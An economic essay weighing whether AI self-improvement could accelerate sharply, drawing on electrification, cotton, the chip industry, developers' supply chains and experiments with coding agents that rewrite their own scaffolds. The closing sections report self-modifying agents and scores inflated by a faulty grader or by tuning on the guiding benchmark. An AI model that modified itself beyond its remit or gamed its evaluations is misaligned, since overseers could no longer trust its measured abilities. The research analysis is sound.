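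During the 1890s some manufacturers divided their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft, so that a manager could stop one group without stopping the others. General Electric, which made motors, was probably the first to do this on a large scale, with 43 motors at its plant in Schenectady, New York. The last step was "unit drive", which put a separate motor on each machine and removed the shafts. Unit drive often needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as the group system, because each motor had to meet its own machine's peak demand, while a group's motor only had to meet the average. In 1926 engineers were still arguing about which system was better.

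Cheaper power alone would have made electrification hardly matter. Fuel made up only about 0.5% to 3% of production costs, and group drive typically saved 20% to 25% of the coal, which is less than 1% of total cost. Devine estimated that even if driving the machines had cost nothing, the saving would have been only about 5%. But in 1901 the engineering professor F. B. Crocker summarised reports from manufacturers who often got 20% or 30% more output from the same floor space, machines and workers.

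The extra output came from changes the motors made possible. Owners could arrange machines in the order of the work, so materials no longer travelled back and forth. Overhead cranes could move through the space where belts used to hang. The rooms were brighter and cleaner, machines ran at steadier speeds, and a breakdown stopped one machine instead of a whole room. Crocker's reports came from enthusiastic early adopters, so they probably overstate the typical gain. But anyone who had applied Amdahl's law in 1890, treating everything except power as fixed, would have predicted a gain of about 5% and missed most of the actual increase.

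### Why productivity rose mainly in the 1920s

The table uses figures from Devine's article and from Devine (1982), *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*. Both productivity columns are indexes with 1879 = 100.

| Year | Electric share of power for driving machinery | Output per hour worked | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | under 1% | 127 | 78 |
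| 1899 | 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

The electric share rose by 28 percentage points between 1909 and 1919, but output per hour rose by only 12%. In the next decade the share rose by 25 points and output per hour by 72%. So the growth in the electric share cannot explain the timing of the productivity gains. During the 1920s unit drive became the most common system, and many companies built new factories designed for it.

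*General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003) finds the same break in total factor productivity, which is output relative to labour and capital combined. In manufacturing, it grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth accelerated in 13 of the 14 major industry groups, which suggests a common cause rather than a few lucky inventions.

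Several components had to change first, and they belonged to different people. Factory owners controlled their buildings, but often had no reason to replace them. Suppose an old steam-powered factory costs $80 per unit of output to run, while a new electric one would cost $60 to run plus $25 to pay for the building and machines. An owner who replaced the old factory would pay $85 instead of $80, but a newcomer who has to build a factory anyway will choose electricity. The better technology therefore spreads only as fast as companies build new factories or old ones wear out. David and Wright consider this the main reason adoption was slow before the 1920s.

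Toolmakers controlled the design of the machines. By 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted 30% of their products for individual motors, but the engineer F. B. Duncan was calling for toolmakers to redesign the machines completely. A 1928 textbook still described building the motor into the machine as only a trend.

Electricity companies controlled most of the cheap power. A large manufacturer could avoid depending on them by generating its own, and in 1909 factories produced the electricity for 64% of their motor capacity. But steam turbines made large power stations much cheaper, and state regulation replaced control by individual towns, which made regional networks easier to finance. Outside suppliers improved so much that generating power in-house was often no longer worth it, and by 1919 purchased electricity ran 57% of motor capacity.

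Managers and workers also had to learn how to use the new factories. Some suppliers tried to speed this up. In 1905 the Detroit Edison Company offered to lend manufacturers motors and to do the engineering and installation for free.

Damron's *Gains from factory electrification* (2025) examines these obstacles using records from individual North Carolina factories. The share of cotton mills using electricity rose from 5% in 1905 to 83% in 1926. Mills that electrified raised their output and productivity compared with mills that did not, and the additional capital and energy they used explain little of the increase in output per worker. Factories that had invested in water power were slower to switch than steam-powered ones. Corporations switched more often than partnerships and individual owners, probably because they could raise money more easily. Being near a hydroelectric plant also helped,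 but only within about 30 kilometres, so an owner who wanted to electrify might have to wait for someone else to build a power line.

The 1920s had other advantages. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and real industrial wages were 50% to 70% higher than a decade earlier, so employers had more reason to save labour and keep experienced workers. Investment was also high, so companies were building new factories. Damron cites estimates that electrification accounts for between a quarter and a half of the growth in manufacturing productivity from 1919 to 1929, which would leave at least half to other causes.

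Other economists doubt parts of this account. *Powering Up Productivity* uses data on American industries and counties from 1890 to 1940, and finds that electricity raised output per worker quickly and for a long time. This need not contradict a long national delay, because a factory can benefit soon after it electrifies, even if most others have not yet done so. But it makes it less likely that managers needed decades to learn how to use motors. Ristuccia and Solomou, in *Can general purpose technology theory explain economic growth?*, compare the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan and find no general boost to productivity from the spread of electric power. But Edquist and Henrekson (2006), in *Technological Breakthroughs and Productivity Growth*, find a long lag between invention and faster productivity growth for steam, electricity and information technology. The evidence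 for a lag is stronger than the evidence that electricity caused most of the productivity growth that followed.

Electrification didn't put one manufacturer far ahead of the rest. General Electric used group drive early, but it made its money by selling motors to other companies. Henry Ford openly promoted the details of his factory's production system, and other manufacturers quickly adopted it. Countries that started later could also move faster. Britain built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, and by the end of the 1930s its factories used electric power about as much as American ones. Japan, which relied entirely on borrowed technology, had electrified further than the United States by 1930, partly because many of its small workshops had never bought steam engines.

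The rise also slowed. American manufacturing productivity grew by slightly less than 2% a year from 1929 to 1937, although the Depression makes those years hard to interpret. Motors could make factories more productive but could not design better motors, so each improvement did little to bring about the next.

### How cotton's shortage moved back and forth

In cotton textiles, spinning and weaving switched places as the slower step. Making cloth requires yarn and weaving in nearly fixed proportions. A weaver who runs out of yarn cannot make up for it by weaving faster, so the elasticity of substitution between yarn and weaving is close to zero.

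In 1733 John Kay patented the flying shuttle, which let a weaver send the thread across the loom by pulling a cord. Weavers could work about twice as fast, but spinners still made one thread at a time on a wheel. Even before the shuttle, it took several spinners to supply one weaver. As the shuttle spread through the cotton industry, yarn became scarce. In 1761 the Society of Arts in London offered a prize for a machine that would let one person spin six threads at once.

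In about 1764, James Hargreaves built the spinning jenny, which spun several threads at once. Richard Arkwright patented a water-powered spinning machine in 1769, and Samuel Crompton completed a machine that combined features of both in 1779. Yarn became plentiful, and there were too few weavers to use it. Edmund Cartwright patented a power loom in 1785, but early versions worked badly, and power looms did not become common until the 1820s.

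The first reversal therefore took about 30 to 45 years from Kay's patent, though much less from when the yarn shortage became severe. A shortage may persist long after an inventor responds to it. In the second reversal, a power loom appeared only six years after Crompton's mule, but manufacturers needed about four decades to make power weaving practical and widespread.

No single person or firm planned this sequence. Most of the inventors controlled only one stage of production, and each success increased the reward for improving a stage that someone else controlled. Output could keep rising over the long run, even though improving either stage alone would soon have stopped raising it.

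### Why bottlenecks attract inventors

In *The Direction of Technological Change* (1969), the economist Nathan Rosenberg uses cotton as a familiar example of a more general pattern. Businesses always want to reduce costs, so this desire cannot explain why they work on one problem and ignore another. Rosenberg argues that imbalances between connected components direct their attention. When one part becomes much faster, engineers can easily see which other part limits the benefit. He calls the resulting chains of inventions "compulsive sequences".

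One of Rosenberg's examples coincided with electrification. In 1900 Frederick Taylor and his colleagues demonstrated cutting tools made of a new steel that stayed hard at high temperatures. The tools cut hard metal at 80 to 100 feet a minute, compared with a previous maximum of about 18 to 22 for heavy cuts. Existing machine tools could not withstand the strain or run fast enough, so toolmakers redesigned nearly everything around the cutting edge over the following decade. According to Devine, the new machines often had a place to attach an electric motor. Toolmakers had therefore removed an obstacle to electrification partly because they were adapting their machines to the new steel.

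A solution may also already exist in another industry. In the 1890s bicycle makers found a faster way to shape the outside of a wheel hub, but drilling the inside then limited how fast they could make hubs. They adopted a drill with an oil channel, which gunmakers had been using on rifle barrels. The oil cooled the cutting edge and cleared away the metal chips, so the drill could go faster.

The historian Thomas Hughes made a similar argument about whole systems in *Networks of Power* (1983). He borrowed the term "reverse salient" from military history, where it means a section of an advancing front that has fallen behind the rest. Engineers identify the lagging part of a system, define it as a specific problem and concentrate on solving it. Thomas Edison's direct-current networks, for instance, could not send electricity much more than a mile without large losses or a lot of expensive copper.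 Engineers solved this problem by switching to alternating current rather than by improving Edison's system. Transformers could raise alternating current to a high voltage for transmission and lower it again at the other end.

Today's bottleneck can therefore ease over time. Under Amdahl's law, the developer that does 30% of the work in-house could speed up the whole by at most about 1.43 times, but if outsiders make the other 70% twice as fast, that limit doubles to about 2.86. In the long run, the pace depends on how quickly people improve the slow part, and its slowness gives them a reason to do so.

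However, a reason to try does not guarantee success. Rosenberg's examples are all solved problems, and he acknowledges that historical examples prove nothing by themselves. Cotton picking is a counterexample. It became one of the slowest steps in growing American cotton after Eli Whitney's gin of 1793 made it easy to remove the seeds. Planters expanded production by using more land and forcing more enslaved people to work it. Despite many attempts to mechanize picking, people still picked most of the crop by hand until after the Second World War, about 150 years after the gin.

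### Which parts of AI resemble a factory in 1900

Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, ask whether generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) is more like the light bulb, the dynamo or the microscope. The light bulb raised productivity as it spread, but its direct effect on growth ended once everyone had it. The dynamo kept improving and led to many further inventions. The microscope made research itself more productive. They conclude that generative AI has characteristics of both the dynamo and the microscope, but warn that economies have taken a long time to absorb such technologies.

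Some of their evidence resembles what happened in the early years of electrification. In one study, an AI assistant made call-centre workers 14% more productive. Yet in a 2025 survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, more than 80% of companies using generative AI saw no tangible effect on company-wide earnings. Many of these companies may be putting AI into an unchanged process, like the mill owners who attached a motor to the old shafts. But the gains might instead be too small to notice across a whole company, or companies might be passing them on to customers because of competition.

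The closest match to the old factory is the physical equipment that AI needs, such as power stations, transmission lines and chip factories, which last for decades. A business that wants AI to run its warehouses or laboratories may also have to replace buildings and machines that still work. The owners of all these assets face the same sunk-cost calculation as the owner of a steam-powered factory did.

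Chips are a less exact match. They are expensive, but their owners usually replace them after several years, so old chips cannot delay a better design for as long as an old factory could. Software is very different, because a company can switch to a better model using the computers and networks it already has. A developer can also supply the same improvement to millions of users at once, while electricity companies had to run a wire to each factory. The forty-year delay is therefore a poor guide to how quickly improvements in AI software will spread.

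People and organisations fall somewhere in between. Employees have to learn which work they can trust an AI system to do, and managers have to rearrange jobs around it. Much of this requires no new buildings, and AI can help by explaining how to use the technology, as Detroit Edison's engineers did. But rapid improvement can give companies a reason to wait, because a department reorganised around this year's model may have to be reorganised again next year. David and Wright note that in some theories of general-purpose technologies, adoption stays slow until suppliers have made the technology cheaper and less risky.

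David (1989) cautioned that the comparison between computers and dynamos has many limitations if taken literally. For takeoff, the most important limitation is that electric motors could not help solve the problems that limited their use. Owners had to wait for human engineers to redesign machine tools and power stations, whereas AI systems can do some of that engineering. If they become good at it, the time from noticing a bottleneck to having a design that removes it could shrink from years to days. Most of the delay would then come from building things such as power stations.

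## The computer chip industry

Computer chips help engineers design better chips, a feedback loop that electric motors lacked. The loop has run for more than half a century, so it is the longest clear record of a product speeding up work on its own successor.

A modern chip holds billions of transistors, the tiny switches that carry out its calculations, which is too many to draw by hand. Engineers instead describe what the chip should do, and design software turns the description into a circuit and then a physical layout. They simulate the circuit to find mistakes, because a mistake that isn't caught before manufacturing can delay the chip by months. Other programs predict how light will spread when a machine prints the layout onto silicon, so that engineers can adjust the pattern in advance. Faster chips let the same engineers simulate a larger design or try more versions of it. This helps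 them produce an even faster chip, which they can use to run the design software for the next one.

The best-known result is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. That amounts to roughly a three-million-fold increase from 1971 to 2014, yet the doubling time stayed much the same. If better chips had strongly increased the industry's ability to improve chips, each doubling should have come sooner than the last.

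### Who owns the parts

No company today owns the whole loop. The table lists the main parts and some of the companies that supply them.

| Component | What it does | Main suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Decides how the chip will work | Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Broadcom |
| Design software | Lays out and checks the circuit | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens |
| Foundries | Manufacture chips for designers | TSMC, Samsung, Intel |
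| Lithography | Prints patterns on silicon with light | ASML, with optics from Zeiss |
| Other factory equipment | Deposits, etches and cleans thin layers | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron |
| Memory | Holds the data a chip is working on | Samsung, SK hynix, Micron |
| Power | Runs factories and data centres | Electricity companies, gas suppliers, turbine makers |

Some of these parts have only one source. ASML is the only company that sells extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which foundries need to make the most advanced chips. ASML in turn needs mirrors from Zeiss.

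More of one part rarely makes up for a lack of another. A large AI model cannot run on fast processors without enough memory, and extra lithography machines do not relieve a shortage of electricity. Better chip design can help somewhat, because a chip that does twice as much work per watt needs half the power for the same job, but someone's factory still has to manufacture every design.

The suppliers also spread improvements among competing customers. Broadcom, which turns its customers' designs into chips that a foundry can manufacture, works with Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. When ASML improves its machines, every foundry that can afford them benefits.

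### Intel as a self-improving company

In 2010 the software engineer Ramez Naam argued that self-improving superintelligences already existed, and gave Intel as an example. *When Machines Improve Machines* (Vinding, 2020) quotes his argument. Naam counts a company as an intelligence formed by people, their computers and their stores of knowledge. Intel used large teams of people and computers to design its microprocessors. Faster processors allowed better simulations, and design software took over more of the work from the hundreds of engineers on each chip. Intel's chips therefore improved its ability to design new ones, but this did not lead to a takeoff.

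Naam pointed out that growth at Intel, Google and most other large technology companies had slowed as they got bigger. Positive feedback is powerful, but negative feedback also tends to slow companies down. In *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?*, a later debate with Dvorsky, Naam gave a mathematical reason to expect this. For many hard problems, exponentially more computing power brings only about linear progress. If each extra item in a problem doubles the work, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more items. Chip layout involves problems of this kind, though engineers can often settle for a good answer instead of the best one.

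Sales and staff numbers are poor measures of how fast chips were improving, because a market can become saturated while the product keeps getting better. But later events support Naam on local takeoff. By the late 2010s TSMC, which manufactures chips that other companies design, had overtaken Intel in manufacturing, even though Intel had spent decades using its own chips to design better ones.

Vinding adds that even a company of Intel's size is a tiny part of the world economy, contributes modestly to it and depends on it entirely. If a developer suddenly had a million times as many agents writing better software, it would soon run short of hardware and energy, and would have to help advance the whole economy to get more. Vinding therefore argues that whether an intelligence explosion can happen depends on whether the economy can grow explosively. He accepts that world growth has sharply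 accelerated in the past, but thinks recent trends in the economy and in hardware give some reason to doubt that it will happen again.

Like Hanson's argument, this counts against a local takeoff more than against a fast one, because a chip company's suppliers could speed up too, especially if they all used the same AI systems.

### Engineers who use chips and engineers who run on them

In *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), Yudkowsky had answered a similar argument, that Moore's law was already recursive because chip engineers used computers. He asked what would happen if Intel's engineers had to work on computers from 1998, or if they received computers from 2018 without any of the knowledge behind them. He guessed that the doubling time would go from eighteen months to nineteen in the first case and to seventeen in the second, which implies that computers were not what limited the engineers.

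A commenter objected that nobody could simulate the newest chips on hardware from 1998. Yudkowsky replied that Intel would connect many old computers, and that these computers would cost little compared with the company's income. He conceded that simulating the physics of new chip technologies might be harder. Neither of them worked at Intel, and Yudkowsky presented his figures as guesses.

He then imagined engineers who were themselves software running on the chips they designed, with robots and instruments that sped up along with them. The first doubling takes eighteen months. The engineers then work twice as fast, so the next takes nine months and the one after that four and a half. All the doublings together would fit into three years. If *y* is the engineers' total working time and chip speed grows as $e^y$, then

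$$\frac{dy}{dt} = e^y, \qquad y = -\ln(C - t),$$

which becomes infinite at the finite date *C*. Physical limits would prevent this, as Yudkowsky noted, and Ord's proof rules it out if there is any minimum to the length of a round.

Yudkowsky used the scenario, which he did not consider realistic, to show how much depends on whether the researchers speed up along with their product. Hanson called the model extremely stark and said it left out the usual elements of even simple growth models.

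AI could make part of Yudkowsky's scenario real. If AI systems did the engineers' work, better chips would let a company run more copies of them or run them faster. But factories and instruments would not automatically speed up, and Yudkowsky accepted that their rate of improvement would set the pace of progress if they were the main limit.

### Eighteen times the research for the same progress

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) estimates how much human effort Moore's law needed. It adds up the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers worldwide, then divides the total by the average income of American men with a college degree to find how many researchers the money could have hired. This number rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while transistor density kept growing by about 35% a year. Research productivity, which the paper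 defines as the growth rate divided by the number of researchers, therefore fell by 6.8% a year, halving about every ten years. It fell even though the researchers had far better computers by 2014.

The size of the increase depends on which companies' research is counted. The blog Nintil questions grouping foundries with companies such as Broadcom and Analog Devices, which may have contributed little to Moore's law. It also suggests that some companies may have become worse at research. Bloom and colleagues tried several measures. The increase was 8-fold when they weighted each firm's spending by the share of its patents that concerned semiconductors, and 26-fold on their broadest measure. They warn that missing some research in the early years would exaggerate the increase, although they included firms that are no longer household names to reduce this problem.

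Moore's law produced about 21 doublings during the 18-fold increase in researchers, so each doubling needed only about 14% more researchers than the one before. The narrow and broad measures give 10% and 16%. These figures are less discouraging for anyone expecting a takeoff than the 18-fold total. If AI systems did the research and ran on the new chips, progress would accelerate without any extra hiring as long as each doubling of chip performance raised research capacity by more than about 14%, beyond the help that engineers already got from their computers. Yudkowsky's guess implies that each doubling raises research capacity by about 1% when engineers use ordinary computers, and would raise it by 100% if the engineers were themselves simulated.

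In that calculation, thinking substitutes for everything else research budgets buy, including test equipment and experimental production. Davidson and colleagues estimate that each doubling of all hardware research inputs has historically led to about five doublings of computing power per dollar. They expect fewer doublings from extra thinking alone, and fewer still as chips approach physical limits. They nevertheless estimate about a 65% chance that chip technology would keep accelerating if AI did all the thinking and people did not hold it back, for example through regulation. They estimate that chips could become about a hundred times better within the current approach and about a million times better before reaching a basic physical limit on the energy efficiency of ordinary computing.

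### How long one round takes

Chip engineers usually need two to three years to get from a concept to tape-out, when they send the finished design to the factory, according to HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip*. A leading-edge factory usually takes at least three years to get from planning to volume production, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk’s Terafab targets 1 million wafers a month after 2032*.

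A new manufacturing process starts with a low yield, meaning many of its chips do not work. Engineers look for the cause of the defects, change one of the hundreds of manufacturing steps and see whether later chips come out better. A wafer, the silicon disc on which a factory prints many chips, spends roughly three months in an advanced factory. If engineers had to wait for finished chips before each new change, they could make only about four changes a year. They go faster by inspecting wafers partway through and running experiments in parallel, but reaching a good yield can still take a year or more.

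The generation time therefore depends on what a company is improving. Davidson and colleagues point out that a new design from a company such as Nvidia can often go straight into an existing factory. A better lithography machine improves chips only after ASML builds it and a foundry installs it. An improvement that needs a new factory takes longest.

OpenAI's first chip, Jalapeño, provides some evidence of how much AI can shorten the design stage. OpenAI (2026) says it went from initial design to tape-out in nine months and that its own models sped up parts of the work. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), who tested the chip for the research firm SemiAnalysis, put the time at about 16 months, counting from the team's first hires in mid-2024. Both figures are well below the usual two to three years.

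The design stage took 16 months, from mid-2024 to late 2025, but OpenAI plans to start using the chip in its data centres only at the end of 2026, so the whole round will take about 30 months. Even if AI had reduced the design stage to nothing, the remaining 14 months would have limited the overall speed-up to about 2.1 times. HotHardware reports that the next version is due in 2028.

OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) describes using AI models to explore possible designs, shorten the cycle of measurement and checking, and fit more arithmetic circuits onto the chip. The models also write software for the chip, and for some parts of one language model, their code ran 1.5 to 1.8 times faster than code by human experts. But nobody designed the same chip without AI, so we cannot tell how much of the time saved came from the models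 and how much from Broadcom's experience. Google has also used AlphaEvolve, an AI agent that writes and tests programs, to simplify a circuit in one of its chips.

### What AI developers have built and what they have announced

Yudkowsky thought an AI might end a developer's dependence on its suppliers by taking over their work. So far, developers have tried to gain control through conventional steps such as hiring engineers, signing contracts and constructing buildings. The table shows their progress as of December 2026.

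| Part | Already exists | Planned or under discussion | Suppliers still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Google's and Amazon's own chips in use; working Jalapeño chips | Large-scale use of Jalapeño; a chip for Anthropic | Foundries, memory makers, design-software firms |
| AI-assisted design | AI did part of the work on Jalapeño | Design cycles of a few weeks at Terafab | Foundries to make and test the designs |
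| Factories | Work begun on a research facility in Texas | Terafab's main factory | ASML, other equipment makers, Intel |
| Power | Gas turbines at an xAI data centre | Gas generators for Terafab | Turbine makers, gas suppliers |

Jalapeño, OpenAI's first chip, did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt at peak on three public language models as the Nvidia systems OpenAI compared it with. This efficiency makes up for some of OpenAI's shortage of electricity. But the company expects only a limited number of systems in 2026, and the chip is for running finished models, not training new ones. OpenAI therefore still depends heavily on Nvidia, as Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) reports. It also needs TSMC to manufacture Jalapeño (Fortune, 2026), Broadcom for networking, and the Canadian company Celestica for circuit boards and server racks. HackerNoon's *OpenAI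 Partners With Broadcom to Build 10GW of Custom AI Chips* describes a plan to install 10 gigawatts of OpenAI-designed chips by the end of 2029, but almost none of it has been carried out yet.

Google has gone further, since its own chips can both train and run models, though it still works with Broadcom to make them. Anthropic is at a much earlier stage. In July 2026 it was discussing a chip with Samsung but had not committed to a design, according to *Anthropic is in talks with Samsung to manufacture a custom AI chip* (Constantin, 2026). In August, Anthropic confirmed that it was looking into building one.

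Anthropic has reduced its dependence on any one chip designer. As Mint's *Anthropic diversifies AI chips, OpenAI turns to Google* reports, it uses chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, and its software sends each job to the chips that suit it best. This setup took years to build, and switching between chips is still difficult, especially for training. It makes replacing one designer's chips with another's easier, but offers less protection against a shortage of manufacturing capacity, because TSMC has made chips for all four companies.

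Anthropic has also signed five-year equipment leases with Broadcom worth $161 billion. According to The Daily Upside's *Broadcom Emerges as Anthropic IPO’s Big Winner*, Anthropic accounts for about half of the computing capacity that Broadcom expects to sell through the start of 2028. Such a large customer can influence what Broadcom builds, but it cannot stop Broadcom from applying what it learns from Anthropic to its work for Google and OpenAI.

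The most ambitious attempt to bring manufacturing in-house is Terafab, a joint venture of Elon Musk's companies Tesla and SpaceX, which bought the AI developer xAI in February 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk unveils $20 billion ‘TeraFab’ chip project* explains that Musk wants one building to make processors, memory and the masks that carry circuit patterns, and to package and test the chips. Engineers could then make a chip, test it, revise the mask and try again without sending wafers from site to site. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, in *馬斯克晶圓雄心* (2026), reports that the aim is to cut a design cycle of six to nine months to a few weeks. If that worked, Terafab would shorten the design cycle and bring more of it under one owner.

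Very little of Terafab exists yet. SpaceX broke ground on a research facility in Austin in April 2026, and the venture hopes to produce its first test chip there around May or June 2027. It aims for volume production at the main factory in the second half of 2028 and a million wafers a month after 2032. Musk has called the dates "very aggressive", and Tom's Hardware notes that Tesla and SpaceX have no experience manufacturing chips.

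Terafab would also depend on many of the suppliers that existing foundries use. Its team has told ASML that it may need up to 100 EUV machines between 2027 and 2030, at a cost of about $40 billion. According to 聯合新聞網, ASML had not allowed for much of this demand in its forecasts because people inside the company thought the project's goals were too ambitious. Delivery of at least one machine may already have slipped from late 2026 to early 2027. International Business Times' *10 Game-Changing Facts About Elon Musk's Terafab AI Chip Megafactory in 2026* (2026) reports that Terafab has approached Applied Materials, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron for other equipment.

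Manufacturing knowledge is harder to buy. Intel is sharing information about its newest process and helping Terafab choose equipment, and Tesla may use Intel's factories if Terafab is late. TSMC is also in talks with Terafab. *Taiwan Semiconductor Wants In on SpaceX's Terafab* (Duprey, 2026) reports that TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, insists that TSMC must operate the factory, but Musk wants his own companies to run it. Terafab has not named a partner for memory, which is supposed to make up 70% of its output. Musk's companies plan to keep buying chips from TSMC, Samsung and Micron in any case.

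A developer can bring power in-house more quickly than any other part. xAI already runs its Colossus 2 data centre on gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, much as many factories in 1909 generated their own electricity. Terafab also plans to use gas generators, according to Jalopnik's *SpaceX And Tesla Are Building A Massive New Factory* (2026). A developer with its own generators does not have to wait for a new power line, but it still has to buy turbines and a steady supply of gas. It may also face local opposition. The civil rights organisation NAACP sued xAI in April 2026 over pollution from the Southaven turbines, and Terafab's plans for power and water caused outrage at a public hearing in Grimes County, Texas, the site of its main factory.

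## AI agents that rewrite themselves around a fixed model

Since 2023, several groups have let an AI system rewrite its own code while they kept one major component, the language model, unchanged. These experiments show roughly how far a system can improve when a major component stays fixed. A chip company can't run a similar test on its own improvements because it can't stop the rest of its industry from changing.

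The code around a model is its scaffold. It includes the instructions the model receives, the tools it can use, and the program that decides when to call the model and what to do with its answers. A coding agent is a model with a scaffold for writing and editing software. Its own scaffold is software too, so it can work on itself in a loop:

1. The agent examines its code, often with records of tasks it failed, and proposes a change.
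2. It writes the change into a copy of itself.
3. A test program gives the copy a set of programming tasks and counts how many it solves.
4. If the copy does well enough, it can propose the next change.

The last step makes the loop recursive. If the original agent wrote every change, the scaffold could still improve, but the agent would not get better at writing changes. Researchers can run both versions to measure how much the feedback adds.

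### An early loop that needed a strong model

In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) started with a short program called an improver. The improver takes another program and a way of scoring it, prompts a language model for several better versions, and returns the one with the highest score. They then gave the improver its own code to improve, and scored each new improver by how well it improved other programs.

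The main task was to find a hidden pattern in strings of ten bits when some examples had wrong labels. With GPT-4 as the fixed model, average scores rose over the first few rounds, but they fell with two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. GPT-3.5 began ahead of GPT-4, at 65% against 61%, but only 12% of its runs gained 3% or more. One change it generated was to replace random bits of text, which does little harm to a short program but can wreck the improver, which then has to write the next change. The strength of the fixed model therefore affected whether scores rose or fell, as well as how fast they changed.

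An improver developed with GPT-4 also helped on tasks not used in its development. It scored 75% on a standard logic problem, compared with 21% for the original improver, but gained less than two points on a problem about assigning facilities to locations. The loop also depended on its scoring program, which calculated an accuracy of more than 1,000% for one version that returned its answers in an unexpected format.

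### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applied the loop to a complete coding agent. The system is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) tests its changes instead. It also keeps a varied population of agents, as in biological evolution.

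The original agent had two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing or replacing whole files. In each round the Darwin Gödel Machine picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the records of a task the parent failed and suggests one general improvement, which the parent then writes into its own code. Any new agent that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent. The agents cannot change the models, the suggestion step or the rules for choosing parents.

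A run of 80 rounds on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from open-source Python projects, took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. The score rose from 20% to 50% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the fixed model. In a separate run on Polyglot, which has exercises in several programming languages, a smaller model, o3-mini, solved the tasks, and the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The agents improved through ordinary engineering, such as adding tools to view selected lines and replace a specific piece of text, or attempting a task several times and picking the best result.

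The table compares the DGM with versions that lack one of its features. The Polyglot scores are for a sample of 50 tasks.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot sample |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 20% | 14% |
| Full DGM | 50% | 38% |
| Original agent writes every change | 39% | 28% |
| Best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30% |
| Only the latest working agent is kept | 23% | 14% |

When the original agent wrote every change, the SWE-bench score still rose by 19 points. Self-improvement added another 11, a little over a third of the total gain. In the full DGM, 51% of new agents could still edit code, compared with 33% when the original agent made them, which is more direct evidence that the agents got better at modifying themselves. However, the full run cost more than twice as much as the version without self-improvement, so some of its advantage may have come from the extra spending.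 Luck is a less likely explanation, at least on Polyglot, where three full runs averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

In the line of agents leading to the final winner, two agents, at rounds 4 and 56, scored below their parents but later had better descendants. This helps to explain why keeping an archive worked better than always building on the current best. When the original agent wrote every change, the gains came early and soon tapered off. The full DGM improved for longer, but Zhang and colleagues leave open whether it would have continued beyond 80 rounds.

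### When a better model replaces a better scaffold

Zhang and colleagues also tested the finished agents with different models. On SWE-bench, switching to the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not help the original agent, which scored 19%, but it raised the evolved agent's score from 50% to 59.5%. The newer model's extra ability seems to have made a difference only with better tools. The model and the scaffold were complements, and improving both raised the score more than improving either alone.

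Polyglot gave almost the opposite result. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a stronger model, replaced o3-mini, the original agent scored 32.0%, more than the evolved agent had reached with o3-mini after 80 rounds. The evolved scaffold raised that score by only 1.3 points. Whenever a developer that cannot train its own models improves a scaffold, it risks its supplier's next model making the work unnecessary.

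### Larger gains in 2026, and signs of levelling off

*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest gain of this kind. Its system compares several attempts before proposing a change, such as one agent's failures on different tasks or two agents' attempts at the same task. With a small open model, Qwen3.6-35B, fixed throughout, the Polyglot score rose from 50.8% to 93.3%, above that of OpenAI's much larger GPT-5. The same scaffold scored 96.9% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, although a model that strong would probably have done well with a simpler scaffold too. Because these scores are so close to 100%, Polyglot is no longer very useful for testing whether the improvement would continue.

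*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether gains carry over. The researchers reran the DGM on a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, alongside the Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM), which favours parents whose descendants do well. Both systems chose which agents to develop using scores on 60 tasks from the SWE-bench Pro benchmark, whereas the original DGM experiment used SWE-bench Verified. The researchers then tested the final agents on those 60 tasks and on two benchmarks that neither system had used during development.

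| Agent | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| DGM | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% |
| HGM | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% |

With DeepSeek, the DGM and HGM gained more than 26 points on the benchmark that guided them and almost nothing on the other two. ELITE, the researchers' own method, uses no task scores. It writes seven changes separately, checks that each resulting program runs, then reads the code and combines the compatible changes. Its gains carried over better but were still much smaller on the other two benchmarks. The HGM's gains also carried over with a second model, Qwen-3.7-Plus, so the poor result with DeepSeek is not a general rule. Still, anyone who measured self-improvement only on the benchmark that guided it could badly overestimate how much more capable the agent had become.

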